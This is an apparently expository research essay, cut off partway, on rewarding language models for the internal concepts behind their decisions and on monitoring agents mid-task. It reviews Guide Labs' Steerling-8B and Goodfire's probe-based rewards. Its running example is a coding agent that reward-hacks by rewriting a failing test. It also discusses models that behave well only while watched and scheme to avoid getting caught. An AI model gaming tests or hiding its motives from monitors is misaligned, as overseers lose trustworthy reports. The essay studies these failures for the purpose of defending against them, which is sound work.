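# Rewarding a model for the concepts it decides with, and monitoring an agent's decisions during a task

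## The proposal and the background it needs

A concept reward is a proposed training signal for language models. Developers already train these models by reinforcement learning. They let a model attempt a task, score the result, and adjust the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score normally depends on what the model writes or does. A concept reward would also depend on which concepts inside the model went into the decision. Guide Labs, a company that builds language models designed to be interpretable, proposed this in June 2026 at the end of its technical report *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. The report also proposes that developers could use the same internal concepts to monitor an AI agent during a task and correct it before the task ends. Guide Labs had not tried either idea when it wrote the report.

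A coding agent is a language model with access to a code repository and some tools. If its task is to make a failing test pass, it can repair the bug in the program or change the test so that it always passes. Steven Byrnes, a researcher who writes on the design of reward functions, mentions a similar case in *Reward Function Design* (2025), in which a model rewarded for passing unit tests can score highly by replacing the tests with a line that returns "True". If the reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, repairing the program and changing the test both earn 1.

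A careful developer would lock the test file, but the agent could still write a program that recognises the test's inputs and prints the expected answers. The developer can then add hidden tests, which is often sensible for code. Some differences between agents, however, don't show up in the result. Suppose two agents both repair the program, one because the program was wrong and the other because it has learned that developers catch edits to tests. Their files are identical, and the agents would behave differently only when nobody was checking. A reward on internal concepts would help with this case, which better tests can't address.

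### Reinforcement learning after pretraining

A language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, in which it learns to predict words in a very large body of text. Supervised fine-tuning usually follows, in which developers collect good answers to instructions and train the model to reproduce them. In reinforcement learning, the model, called the policy at this stage, produces its own attempts instead of reproducing collected answers, and a reward measures how good each attempt was.

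For open-ended tasks, the reward often comes from a second model trained to judge quality. When a program can check the answer, developers can instead use a simple scoring function that gives a positive reward for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* calls this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The test in the coding case provides this kind of reward.

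One common algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). As *The Five Stages of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it, the model attempts the same problem several times, and the algorithm uses the rewards to tell stronger attempts from weaker ones and update the model's weights. Standard GRPO converts each reward into an "advantage" by subtracting the average of the group's rewards and dividing the result by their standard deviation.

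In an invented example, the coding agent makes eight attempts, of which four repair the program, two rewrite the test, and two fail. The rewards are six ones and two zeros, with an average of 0.75 and a standard deviation of about 0.43. Every passing attempt gets an advantage of about +0.58 and every failure about −1.73, so the update reinforces a rewritten test as strongly as a repair. Now suppose the developer can reliably tell that the idea of altering the test drove two of the attempts, and takes their reward away. The rewards become four ones and four zeros, the repairs get +1, and the rewritten tests get −1 along with the failures. A concept reward works this way, and the difficulty is in reliably telling which idea drove an attempt.

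With agents, the problem extends over many steps. An agent repeatedly reasons in text, calls a tool such as a file editor, and reads the output. Its trajectory is the full sequence of reasoning, tool calls and observations in one task. A decision point is where the agent commits to one action over another in the trajectory, such as opening the test file for editing instead of the program. A reward based on the final result arrives only after the last step, which may come long after the edit.

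### Looking inside the model

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token (a word or a piece of one) into a long list of numbers, called the hidden state, and revises it layer by layer using information from the surrounding text. To choose a token, the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token *y* in its vocabulary. It multiplies the final hidden state *h* entry by entry with a stored list of numbers *W_y* and adds up the products. A higher logit makes the token more probable. Tool calls also consist of tokens, so an agent's choice between two files depends on logits too.

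Here, a concept is a variable inside the model paired with a human description of what it stands for. A concept library is the fixed list of concepts that a model or a monitor can report. A reading is the number an instrument gives for a concept at one point in the computation. Researchers have several instruments for taking readings, some much more closely tied to the model's own workings than others.

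The simplest method is a probe, a small classifier that a researcher trains on hidden states. One could record the states of a coding agent while it tampers with tests and while it doesn't, label them, and train the probe to tell them apart. In the August version of Guide Labs' report, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) point out that a successful probe shows that the hidden state contains a piece of information, but not that the model uses it.

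A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns, without labels, to rebuild a trained model's hidden states from a large dictionary of features, with only a few active at a time. People then name the features by looking at the texts that activate them. In *Interpretable Intelligence*, Adebayo (2026) acknowledges that the method has found striking features, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge. He also cites findings that autoencoders with random components match fully trained ones on several tests, and that different random seeds yield different features. Adebayo runs Guide Labs and is arguing for a rival product, but the findings come from other researchers, and they bear directly on whether a reward should rely on such a feature.

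A concept bottleneck, introduced by Koh and colleagues in 2020, builds the concepts into the model itself. One part of the network maps the input to a list of human-labelled concepts, another predicts the answer from that list alone, and training penalises errors in both the concepts and the answer. No fixed list can hold everything a language model needs, so Guide Labs loosened the design for its model Steerling-8B, which has about 33,000 named concepts, about 100,000 more that it learned on its own during training, and a residual, the part of a prediction that belongs to no concept. A concept layer just before the output adds these parts together, so each concept's contribution to each logit can be calculated.

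### What Guide Labs proposed, and what it has done

Guide Labs makes the proposal in two sentences of the report's conclusion. It writes that developers could define rewards in terms of concepts, so that training would shape both what a model says and "which concepts it uses to decide". It also writes that the same structure allows a developer to break an agent's decisions down into inspectable concepts "that are monitored and corrected mid-trajectory". The second sentence doesn't report a result, although it is in the present tense. Both sentences are in a list of "prospects" that the company finds "tantalizing", and neither comes with a reward formula, an experiment or an agent. Guide Labs also acknowledges in the conclusion that training stopped at supervised fine-tuning, so the report's Steerling-8B had not been through any reinforcement learning.

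The report also has a less obvious gap in its concept library. Guide Labs says it fixed the concepts before training and that they are mostly topics describing the content of passages of text, such as gradient descent, state elections and Mediterranean cuisine. A reward for the coding agent would need something like "changing the check instead of the thing it checks", which is not a topic. A topic such as software testing would presumably be active whichever file the agent edited. Guide Labs expects later libraries to be hierarchical and adaptive, and to let individuals define and extend the vocabulary. Building such a library looks like at least as much work as adding a reinforcement learning stage.

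Steerling-8B would also be a poor choice for the coding case. After the second stage of training, it solved 8.5% of the problems in HumanEval and 11.0% of those in MBPP, two collections of short programming exercises. Testing the full proposal on a coding agent would require a stronger model with the same kind of concept layer.

The company has carried out fine-tuning that tries to keep the concept layer intact. Madsen and colleagues took the variant of a public instruction-and-answer dataset without tool use, labelled the text with concepts, and trained on it while keeping most of the penalties that maintain the concept layer. The share of each prediction that passes through concepts rose slightly, from 0.876 to 0.893, and a score for how well the concepts match their human labels rose from 3.77 to 3.81. A penalty for overlap between named and discovered concepts got worse, rising from 1.546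 to 2.863, and the team offers only a hypothesis for why.

This is only mildly encouraging for anyone who wants to go on to reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning trained the concept layer to report accurately which concepts occur in a text. A concept reward would instead be meant to make decisions rest on some concepts and not on others, and it would reward the model for producing the desired readings. The main objection to the proposal is that readings may stop being accurate once the model is rewarded for them, and supervised fine-tuning did not test this.

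There is somewhat more evidence on correction, all of it from single answers. In *Alignment Without Retraining* (March 2026), Guide Labs identified the concepts behind a harmful output, such as instructions for an explosive device, and then suppressed those concepts while the model ran, an intervention researchers call steering. Adebayo reports that this kind of suppression cut harmful outputs from 80% to 29%. In June Guide Labs opened a chat service, Clarity, in which users can steer the model themselves. In one demonstration, suppressing a concept named "Person-Role Nouns" turned a description of a male computer scientist into a gender-neutral one. A person picks the concept and looks at one reply. Neither case resembles a long task in which the agent has already acted and the correction must come before its next step.

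Judging by their subjects, the four posts Guide Labs published between the June report and the end of October 2026 don't fill the gap. They cover a data loader, the editing of cell data, scaling laws, and inference for text-diffusion models, and none of their titles mentions a concept reward or a monitored agent. The most relevant, *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026), reports that larger models of this design detect the labelled concepts more accurately and that more training data brings the concepts closer to their human meaning. If that holds at larger sizes, a future concept reward would be based on better readings, but the post contains no experiment on decisions.

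### Why outputs leave the process open

The case for concept rewards does not depend on Steerling-8B. It starts from how the algorithm uses an ordinary reward, which affects the update only through a score on the model's output. Two internal processes that produce the same outputs on the training tasks get the same scores, so the reward does not favor either one. Which one the model ends up with depends on other things, such as its tendencies from pretraining and how easily it can learn each process. The two processes may still produce different outputs on tasks that training never covered.

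Adebayo gives an example from outside reinforcement learning. A transformer trained on records of Manhattan taxi rides gave nearly perfect turn-by-turn directions, but the map that researchers recovered from it had streets at impossible angles and flyovers crossing other roads. Madsen and colleagues describe the general case using the Rashomon set, statisticians' term for the collection of models that perform about equally well on a task but work differently inside. They say that a fixed concept library narrows this set because every trained model must express its output through the same variables. But two models with the same library could still base their decisions on different concepts from it, so a reward over concepts would add a constraint that the architecture does not supply.

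The argument becomes more worrying when it is applied to motives. Some researchers expect powerful AI systems to pursue reward for its own sake, others expect a mix of habits that depend on context, and others expect an almost arbitrary long-term goal. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, observes that these predictions share a justification, which is that a system with any one of these motivations would behave in ways that reinforcement learning favours. Good scores in training are therefore weak evidence about which motivation a system has. A system with bad aims and enough understanding of its situation would also produce good outputs while its developers are watching, because doing so serves almost any aim.

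Byrnes calls a reward function "behaviorist" if it depends only on externally visible behaviour or on the state of the world, and he counts almost every reward function in the literature on reinforcement learning and language models as one. The exceptions depend on something inside the learner. Rewards for curiosity or novelty are an example from machine learning, and Byrnes thinks human social drives are another, since a person can feel pride just by imagining a friend's approval. A concept reward is clearly an exception too. A grader that reads an agent's written reasoning is harder to classify, because the reasoning is text the model produces and may not reflect the computation behind its action.

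In *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025), Byrnes goes further than the claim that rewards underdetermine motives. Punishing a system for lying looks the same from outside as punishing it for getting caught lying, and he argues that the system will end up with a motive to avoid getting caught, so that sneaky violations go unpunished, are rewarded, and become a habit. This conclusion requires that the system break rules undetected often enough during training and that reinforcement learning be the main process shaping it. Byrnes mainly has a future, brain-like kind of AI in mind, and he extends the argument to language models only if their competence comes overwhelmingly from reinforcement learning. Someone who thinks that pretraining leaves a model with mostly decent habits can accept that rewards underdetermine motives and still reject his prediction.

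Even the milder view gives developers a reason to want some influence over a model's internal process. Nobody knows how to reliably find where a model represents its goals and rewrite them directly. It is much easier, though still hard, to find a direction in the hidden state that becomes active when the model is gaming its task. Developers can include a measurement of that activity in the reward and let training search for the changes that researchers cannot make by hand. Any errors in the measurement then become errors in the reward, so training can reinforce the wrong behavior, just as it can when the reward comes from a test suite.

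In the coding case, a reward that penalised the presence of concepts to do with tests would punish an honest agent for understanding its task. An agent that repairs the program properly will still read the test, reason about it, and very likely consider briefly what it permits. Concepts to do with tests, perhaps even with altering them, will therefore be active in its hidden state at the decision point. Guide Labs refers to the concepts a model "uses to decide", so whether the proposal works depends on what "uses" means.

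## What it means for a model to use a concept in a decision

The claim that a coding agent "used" the idea of altering a test could mean that a probe can find the idea in the agent's hidden state, that changing the idea inside the model would change what the agent does, or that the idea helped cause a particular edit. A concept reward scores individual decisions, so it needs evidence that the idea helped cause the edit. Most tools for looking inside a model show only that an idea is present or that the model can respond to it.

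### Presence, effect and contribution

A probe's accuracy depends only on whether the hidden state contains the information. After an agent reads a test file, its hidden state will contain information about that file. A probe for "the test file is open to editing" could therefore be right every time, even if nothing later in the agent's computation uses that information. According to Guide Labs' technical report, Ravichander and colleagues (2021) found that probes detected features that were present in the token embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent tokens as they enter the model) but that the model did not use to reach its answers. The report also cites older studies in which probes recovered information with high accuracy from randomised embeddings, where high accuracy can't be evidence that a model has learned to use anything.

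Amnesic probing, which Elazar and colleagues introduced in 2021, tests whether a model uses a property by erasing it from the hidden state and comparing the model's predictions before and after. If the predictions stay the same, the model probably wasn't relying on the property in that form. If they change, that is much better evidence of use than a probe's accuracy, though the erasure may also have removed something else that was mixed up with the property.

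Guide Labs concludes that amnesic probing prevents some false discoveries but doesn't fully establish whether a model uses a concept that is present in it. This seems slightly harsh, since erasing the information does test whether it matters to the model's behaviour. But researchers usually report the effect over many inputs, and a reward has to score one decision at a time.

A researcher can change an agent's decision by adding a concept's direction to the hidden state strongly enough, even if that direction was inactive when the agent decided by itself. This shows that the model can respond to the concept, but not that it used the concept in its original decision. A concept may also have contributed to a decision that would have been the same without it, because other concepts were enough to produce that decision.

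The effects of separate interventions also may not add up. In activation patching, a researcher replaces part of a model's internal activity with activity from another run. Guide Labs' *Steering Interpretable Language Models* points out that patching two directions together may not produce the sum of their separate effects. A developer who tests ten concepts one at a time therefore cannot assume that the ten measured effects together explain the decision.

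In *Causal interpretation of neural network computations with Contribution Decomposition*, Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) observe that most existing methods look for activation patterns that correlate with human concepts. Their method examines how hidden neurons drive the network's output. Guide Labs instead builds the model so that contributions to the output can be calculated directly, at least for the last step.

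### How the concept layer divides a score

Steerling-8B's transformer produces a hidden state *h* in the usual way, and two small networks take *h* as input. One gives each of 33,732 named concepts an activation between 0 and 1. The other does the same for 101,196 unnamed concepts, which the model formed by itself during training. Guide Labs calls the named concepts "known" and the unnamed ones "unknown". Each concept also has an embedding, a list of numbers that is as long as *h* and doesn't change with the input.

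The layer multiplies each concept's embedding by its activation and adds up the results. This gives a named part *k̂* and an unnamed part *û*. The residual *ε* is whatever remains of the hidden state after subtracting both:

*h* = *k̂* + *û* + *ε*

The last operation in the model is linear, so the logit of any token *y* splits in the same way:

logit(*y*) = *k̂*·*W_y* + *û*·*W_y* + *ε*·*W_y*

As before, *W_y* is the stored list for token *y*, and the dot means multiplying entry by entry and adding the products. Within the named part, a concept *i* with activation *k_i* and embedding *K_i* adds *k_i* × (*K_i*·*W_y*) to the logit. A concept therefore adds a lot when it is strongly active and its embedding matches the token well. We can calculate these amounts without estimation from numbers the model already computes.

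After mid-training, the second stage of the model's training, the layer keeps only the 32 most active named concepts and the 128 most active unnamed ones at each position. A person inspecting a token then has at most 160 concepts to look at instead of about 135,000. The caps matter for a reward because a concept's absence from the list is only weak evidence that it played no role. The named concept that ranks 33rd, for example, adds nothing to the named part, and whatever it would have added goes into the residual by definition.

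The split is also exact only because the residual is defined as whatever is left over. The three parts would add up to *h*, and the logits would be the same, even if the two small networks produced random activations. *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) described an earlier, stricter design with no residual in the sum, so a prediction could only go through concepts. Guide Labs kept the residual in Steerling-8B because removing it made the model worse. In a test with a model of about 1.5 billion parameters, accuracy on HellaSwag, a benchmark of everyday reasoning, levelled off at around 0.31 without the residual and 0.36 with it.

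A forum post about the model, also titled *Steerling-8B*, objects that the concepts could make the model look interpretable without having any causal effect on its decisions. The algebra gives this objection some support, since the residual would make up the difference if the concept activations changed in an ordinary run. The best reply is that training randomly drops part of the residual, which discourages the model from depending on it. Guide Labs raised the drop rate from 10% to 30% for mid-training. In a more direct test, Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) reports that removing the residual from the finished model had only a small effect on several benchmark tasks. If that is right, the concept parts contain most of what the model needs for those tasks, and the split between concepts and residual is not just a matter of definition.

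### Five conditions for a trustworthy attribution

Guide Labs lists five conditions that a model's training should meet before anyone trusts an attribution, which is a statement of how much each variable contributed to an output.

- Nativeness: the variables take part in the computation that produces the output. A probe fails this condition, because the model runs in the same way without it.
- Agreement: the attribution predicts the effect of an edit before anyone makes the edit. If Δ is the observed change in a logit and Δ̂ is the predicted change, then |Δ − Δ̂| must not exceed a chosen tolerance *ξ*.
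- Validity: the edits put the model into states that its training prepared it for. Otherwise the result may only show how the model behaves in unfamiliar conditions.
- Interpretation: the human description of each variable is accurate.
- Coverage: the variables together account for at least a chosen fraction *ζ* of the prediction, and the developers report the residual.

Nativeness, agreement and validity concern the variable's causal role, while interpretation and coverage concern whether a person can learn anything from the description. An attribution can satisfy one group and fail the other. In Guide Labs' example, a variable labeled "sports" also carries information about gender. The numbers correctly predict the effect of editing the variable, but the label is incomplete.

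The concept layer achieves agreement with a tolerance of zero for one particular edit, which sets a concept's activation to zero in the sum and keeps the residual at its old value. If the concept added 0.5 to a logit, the logit falls by exactly 0.5. If the layer recalculated the residual after the edit, the residual would grow by exactly the amount the edit removed, and the logit wouldn't change. The guarantee doesn't extend to edits in earlier layers, where Guide Labs applies much of its steering, because those changes pass through the rest of the transformer before they reach the concept layer.

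The evidence on interpretation is reasonable, but it is mostly for whole passages of text. Guide Labs reports that the model detects named concepts in held-out text with an AUC of 96.2%, which is the chance that a passage containing a concept gets a higher reading than a passage without it. The label-match score of 3.77 before fine-tuning is the average rating out of 5 that a language model gave after looking at the tokens each concept most strongly promotes.

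Guide Labs also asked people to evaluate the library. The company sampled 100 concepts and gave annotators only the words most characteristic of each one. Annotators judged that the words formed a recognisable concept in 55% of responses, and called them borderline in 27% and incoherent in 17%. They then compared names for the same word lists, and rated the library's machine-written names 3.98 out of 5 on average, against 3.50 for names written by people. This is encouraging about the names, but the study compared them with words from the training text, not with the variables inside the model.

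A concept reward would need accurate readings at a decision point, which may be a single token. Most of the training labels show only that a concept occurs somewhere in a chunk of text, and for code a chunk is usually around 256 tokens long. Under the training penalty, a concept counts as found if it becomes active at any token in the chunk. A model could therefore score well even if the concept was active at the wrong moment, such as when the agent reads the test file instead of when it chooses which file to edit. Guide Labs did use about 400 million tokens with labels for individual tokens during mid-training, but only to teach the model to respond to steering.

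### How much of a prediction the concepts carry

Guide Labs measures coverage with a score that it calls "concept contribution". For each prediction, the score compares the size of the concept parts with the size of all three parts:

(|*k̂*·*W_y*| + |*û*·*W_y*|) / (|*k̂*·*W_y*| + |*û*·*W_y*| + |*ε*·*W_y*|)

The vertical bars mean that the formula ignores whether a part raises or lowers the logit. Averaged over predictions on held-out text, the score rose from 0.851 before mid-training to 0.876 after it. The formula adds the named and unnamed parts together, so the score doesn't show how much of what the model does goes through concepts that people can name. A score of 0.876 could come from a model that relies almost entirely on named concepts or from one that hardly uses them. The earlier figure of "over 84%" in Guide Labs' release post also combines the two parts.

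In one experiment, Guide Labs compressed the embeddings of the unnamed concepts to save memory and left the named ones unchanged. In the company's smaller test model, the coverage score fell from about 0.90 to about 0.80, and the model relied more on its residual. This suggests, indirectly, that unnamed concepts contributed noticeably to that model's output. The experiment doesn't show the named concepts' share for Steerling-8B, which a developer would most want to know before rewarding named concepts.

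The unnamed concepts can still have meanings that people recognise. *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (Guide Labs, 2026) labelled them after training by looking at the tokens each one promotes, and found concepts for British spelling, for the word "you" in six languages and for broken Unicode characters. The unnamed concepts mostly scored between 0.20 and 0.30 for coherence, and the named ones between 0.35 and 0.45. A developer could add the new labels to the library, but training included no penalty to keep the unnamed concepts close to a human meaning. A developer would also be unlikely to reward an agent for basing a decision on a concept like British spelling.

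A coverage score can also be high when the residual is decisive. Suppose the named concepts add 5.0 to a logit, the unnamed concepts subtract 4.9, and the residual adds 1.0. The score is 9.9 divided by 10.9, or about 0.91. But the concepts nearly cancel out, and the residual contributes 1.0 of the final 1.1. I expect cases this extreme to be rare, but a developer can't learn from an average over ordinary text how common they are when an agent makes a decision.

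### A choice depends on the difference between two scores

Even a perfect account of one logit would not explain a choice. A model turns its logits into probabilities by comparing them, so adding the same amount to every logit changes nothing. If only two options are realistic, *A* and *B*, the probability of *A* is

1 / (1 + *e*^−(logit(*A*) − logit(*B*)))

A concept's effect on the choice between *A* and *B* depends on how much more it adds to *A*'s logit than to *B*'s. In Steerling-8B, a named concept's contribution to this difference is *k_i* × *K_i*·(*W_A* − *W_B*), which is as easy to calculate as its contribution to a single logit.

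In an invented example, the coding agent has read the failing test and is about to name the file it will edit. One option leads to fixing the program and the other to editing the test, and a single token separates them. The layer gives these amounts:

| Source | Added to "fix the program" | Added to "edit the test" | Difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Software testing | +2.0 | +2.0 | 0.0 |
| The user's instruction | +1.1 | +0.2 | +0.9 |
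| Passing the check | +0.5 | +1.1 | −0.6 |
| Unnamed concepts | +0.7 | +0.4 | +0.3 |
| Residual | +0.3 | +0.2 | +0.1 |
| Total | 4.6 | 3.9 | +0.7 |

A difference of 0.7 gives the agent a 67% chance of fixing the program. Without "passing the check", the difference would be 1.3 and the chance 79%. Without "the user's instruction", the difference would be −0.2 and the chance 45%.

"Software testing" adds more than any other concept to the logit for fixing the program, but it doesn't affect the choice between the two files. It would still come first in a list of the largest contributors to the chosen token. The list would also include "passing the check" as a reason for the fix, because it adds 0.5 to that logit, even though it adds more to the logit for the test file and so makes the fix less likely. A reward based on the list would credit the agent for relying on the concept that pulled it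 towards the test file.

The result depends on which alternatives the developer compares. Suppose the agent can also ask the user what to do, and this option has a logit of 3.0, none of which comes from "software testing". The agent then fixes the program 59% of the time, edits the test 29% of the time and asks 12% of the time. Removing "software testing" makes asking the most likely option at 50%, while fixing falls to 33% and editing to 17%. The concept still doesn't affect the choice between the two files, but it strongly affects whether the agent changes either one without asking.

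The word "use" also has to cover concepts that are outweighed. In the example, "passing the check" contributes −0.6 to a decision that will probably go the other way. The agent is sensitive to the concept, but a person who felt the same temptation and resisted it might deserve credit. A developer has to decide whether a concept reward should penalise any contribution from "passing the check" or only one large enough to change the outcome.

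Given the same two tokens, a concept in Steerling-8B always favours the same one, whatever the task. This follows from the formula for the difference, because an activation can't be negative and the embeddings and token lists stay the same after training. Suppose another user says that the program is correct and asks the agent to repair a faulty test. "The user's instruction" should now favour the test file, but if the options are the same two tokens, it will still favour the program. The model can get around this by using a narrower concept for each kind of request, or by relying on the residual. A broad concept like following instructions isn't enough on its own at this point in the model, although it is the sort of concept a developer would most like to reward.

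### What happens before the concept layer

The concept layer comes after all 32 layers of the transformer, so the model has already read the files, combined the information and done whatever it does that resembles weighing the options before it calculates any concept activation. The split is exact for the final linear step but doesn't show how the model arrived at the hidden state. Guide Labs describes inherent interpretability as a guarantee for specified questions about attribution, not a claim that people can understand the entire model.

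This limit matters most for the two agents that both repair the program, one because the program was wrong and the other because developers catch edits to tests. The concept activations depend only on the final hidden state, so if the two agents reach the same state through different computations, every reading and every contribution will be identical. For example, an early layer in the second agent could represent that the developers would notice an edit, and later layers could turn that into strong activity for "the user's instruction". The readings would then look like those of an agent following instructions. The agents might end up with different final hidden states, which could make the readings distinguish them, but nothing in the architecture ensures this.

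Ismail and colleagues trace a concept further back, to the input tokens, using integrated gradients. This method starts with an input token replaced by a blank and moves in small steps towards the real token. At each step it measures how quickly the concept's activation changes, then averages these measurements to give the token a score. A developer could use the scores to check whether "the user's instruction" became active because of the user's message or because of a comment in the test file. However, the scores are numerical approximations, unlike the exact split. They also connect a concept to words in the input without identifying the steps in between, so a calculation about getting caught could still go unnoticed.

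Guide Labs could presumably put a concept layer earlier in the transformer, closer to where the model forms its decision. But the layers after it are not linear, so the concepts' contributions to the output would no longer add up exactly. I don't see a way to get both an earlier layer and exact contributions with this design. To study the earlier computation, a developer would need to combine the concept layer with interventions or another tracing method, and accept less certain results.

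### Decisions that take more than one token

The worked example assumed that the agent made its choice at a single token. In a real trajectory, the agent may write several paragraphs of reasoning before it calls a tool. If it has already written that it will change the expected value in the test, the name of the test file is almost certain to follow. The contributions at that token may then reflect copying a file name more than the agent's reason for choosing the file. The agent made the decision somewhere in the reasoning, or perhaps before it, so a developer who reads only the tool call will miss it.

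Guide Labs handles longer outputs by adding up each concept's contributions to the tokens in a chunk. In the company's demonstration, a user asks whether to put all their savings into one stock, and the leading concepts for part of the answer include "Risk and Danger", "Investing and Capital Markets" and "Second-Person Address". This is a helpful summary of what the passage is about, but the sum covers only the tokens the model produced and doesn't compare them with an alternative answer, so it has the same problem as the list with "software testing" at the top.

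The exact split into one amount per concept does not apply when a developer compares two whole sequences, such as the full edit to the program and a full edit to the test. The log-probability of a token is its logit minus the logarithm of a sum over the entire vocabulary, and that sum doesn't separate by concept. The hidden states also differ after the first token at which the sequences differ, so from there on the developer is comparing how the model continues two different texts.

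Steerling-8B is a diffusion model that fills in blocks of 64 tokens in any order, so the token that settles the choice may not be the first one in reading order. Most coding agents write from left to right, which makes that token easier to find, but they have no concept layer. For either kind of model, the developer has to choose a decision point and an alternative action before there is any difference to split, and a poor choice of either can produce an exact result for the wrong comparison.

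## Three kinds of reward computed from a model's internals

A developer could turn readings of a model's internals into a reward in several ways. Suppose the coding agent finishes its task and writes a short summary of its changes. An output-grading reward uses a model's internals to judge the summary, for example by checking whether they represent any of its claims as false when the model reads it. A presence reward scores how active a concept is in the policy's own hidden state, so it could subtract points whenever "altering the test" becomes active. A contribution reward scores how much a concept pushed the policy towards the action it took, so it would subtract points only when "altering the test" pushed the policy towards the edit it made.

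Guide Labs' phrase about the concepts a model "uses to decide" describes a contribution reward. The closest experiments on language models used output-grading and presence rewards, which behave differently in ways that matter for the proposal:

| | Output-grading reward | Presence reward | Contribution reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model it reads | A frozen copy or another model | The policy | The policy |
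| What it scores | The quality of the text | How active a concept is | How much a concept favoured the chosen action |
| Two policies write the same text through different internal processes | Same reward | Reward can differ | Reward can differ |
| The policy takes a different action from the same point | Reward can differ | Same reward at that point | Reward can differ |

### Using internals to grade an answer

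In February 2026, researchers at Goodfire, an interpretability company, trained the open model Gemma-3-12B-IT to make fewer false factual claims, or hallucinations. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) describes their method, reinforcement learning from feature rewards (RLFR). Fact-checking is too slow and expensive for ordinary reinforcement learning because a person or a strong model must search the web for each claim. But earlier studies had found that a model's hidden states often contain information about whether a claim is true, even when the model makes a false one. The team therefore ran the searches once, trained probes to predict the verdicts, and used the probes in the reward.

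To get the verdicts, the team gave Gemma about 21,000 questions that call for long factual answers in fields such as biography, medicine and law. A stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, picked out about 5 million checkable claims from the answers and looked each one up twice. It found support for 65% of the claims and none for 23%, or about 15 unsupported claims per answer. The rest were unclear.

A localization probe marks the words that make up each claim, and a classification probe estimates the probability that the claim is false. If the estimate is at least 0.7, the policy receives the claim again in a separate context, where it can maintain the claim, retract it by saying that it isn't sure, or correct it with a specific replacement. In one case, it corrected the number of World Series titles Babe Ruth won from 12 to seven.

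Two more probes grade the response. One estimates the probability that a correction fixed the error without adding a new one, and the other the probability that a retraction withdrew the right part of the claim. The team trained them on about 489,000 corrections and 138,000 retractions that Gemini had graded. Rules then turn the estimate into a reward. An unreadable response earns −0.2, while a vague response or a decision to maintain the claim earns 0. A correction can earn up to 0.95, but a retraction only about 0.65, because retracting is easier and the team wanted some corrections too.

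During training, the probes are applied to a frozen copy of the original Gemma as it processes the policy's text, not to the policy itself. The reward therefore depends only on the text, and two policies that write the same correction for different reasons get the same reward. By Byrnes's definition this is a behaviorist reward, even though it is computed from hidden states. The work is evidence that internals can help a developer judge an answer, but it doesn't test whether they can be used to reward the process that produced it.

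Goodfire's *Features as Rewards*, a post that accompanies the paper, explains that the frozen copy also keeps the training gradient from passing through the probes, so the policy can raise its reward only by writing different text. After training, the team ran the reward probes on the policy's own hidden states, and they picked out successful responses as well as they did when run on the frozen copy. This is encouraging for monitoring, although the reward never depended on the readings from the policy's own hidden states, so training put little pressure on the policy to distort them.

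### What the 58% reduction consists of

RLFR's main result is a 58% reduction in hallucinations, but most of that reduction depends on still running the probes after training. On the 999 test questions, the original Gemma made about 17.5 false claims per answer, while the trained policy made about 15.8 without the probes, a 10% reduction.

The number of false claims per answer fell to about 9.6 when the probes flagged claims during writing and the system inserted the policy's responses into the answer, which accounts for another 35 percentage points. The model can't easily build on an error it has just taken back, and reading its own corrections seems to make it more careful. The responses also dealt properly with about 3.1 of the remaining false claims but made about 0.9 true ones false. That left about 7.4 false claims per answer and accounts for the last 13 points.

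Without reinforcement learning, the original Gemma achieved a 31% reduction with the same probes and inserted responses. Training raised the whole system's reduction to about 57%. Best-of-32 sampling, in which the policy writes 32 responses to each flagged claim and the probes help choose one, brought it to 58%.

Training mostly changed how the model responded to a flag. In a version that didn't insert the responses, the original Gemma properly corrected or retracted 17% of the false claims that the probes had caught, and the trained policy did so for 52%. About two thirds of the policy's successes were retractions, which leave the false claim in the answer and add a sentence withdrawing it. This is better than leaving the claim alone, but readers might expect more from a reported 58% reduction.

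The policy also learned to abandon true claims that the probes had flagged by mistake. In the same version, the original Gemma maintained 37% of these claims, while the trained policy maintained almost none. This did little harm because there was only about one mistaken flag per answer, and the 58% figure already accounts for it. But maintaining a claim earned no reward, so the policy had no incentive to check whether a flag was right. RLFR would reward the same retraction equally whether the policy had rechecked the fact or accepted the flag without checking.

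The best evidence for using internals comes from a comparison with Gemma's own judgment. Prasad and colleagues drew 256 responses to each flagged claim from the untrained model, then used either the probes or Gemma's marks out of ten to help choose one. The responses chosen with the probes dealt properly with 34% of the caught false claims, against 22% for those chosen with Gemma's marks. Gemma's hidden states evidently contained information about the quality of a response that Gemma didn't use when asked for a mark. The team spent about $3,800 computing rewards with the probes for the first 300 training steps, and estimates that using Gemini with web search instead would have cost about $344,000.

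The side effects seem modest. The trained policy made about as many factual claims per answer as before, and the largest change on ten standard benchmarks was a two-point fall on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. In about 3% of the answers with inserted responses, a mistaken retraction disrupted the rest of the text. In one such answer, the policy discussed a Supreme Court case, then wrote that it had never heard of the case and kept retracting its statements about it.

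A weakness of the evaluation is that Gemini graded both the test answers and the probes' training data. If the probes learned some of Gemini's mistakes, the evaluation could count those mistakes as successes. The team audited the labels by hand, which reduces this risk.

### Reading the policy itself

*From Rewarding What Models Say to How They Think* (Han, Shan and colleagues, 2026) describes a reward computed from the policy's internals. The team trained small models from the open Qwen3 family to solve mathematics problems. For each solution, a separate network of about 46 million parameters takes as input the policy's final-layer hidden states and its attention weights, which record how much each token drew on earlier ones. The network condenses these into 64 variables, passes information between the variables most strongly linked by attention, and produces one score. The team calls this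 network an attention process reward model.

The team first trained the network on pairs of solutions to the same problem, one correct and one incorrect, so that it would give the correct solution a higher score. It also scrambled the attention weights of correct solutions and trained the network to prefer the originals. During reinforcement learning, the score is added to the ordinary advantage. If *A* is the ordinary advantage of a solution, *s* is its score and *s̄* is the average score in its group, the new advantage is

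*A* + *β*(*s* − *s̄*)

The number *β* sets how much the score counts. The score applies only when the group contains both right and wrong answers. Because training changes the policy's attention patterns, the team periodically updates the reward model on new solutions.

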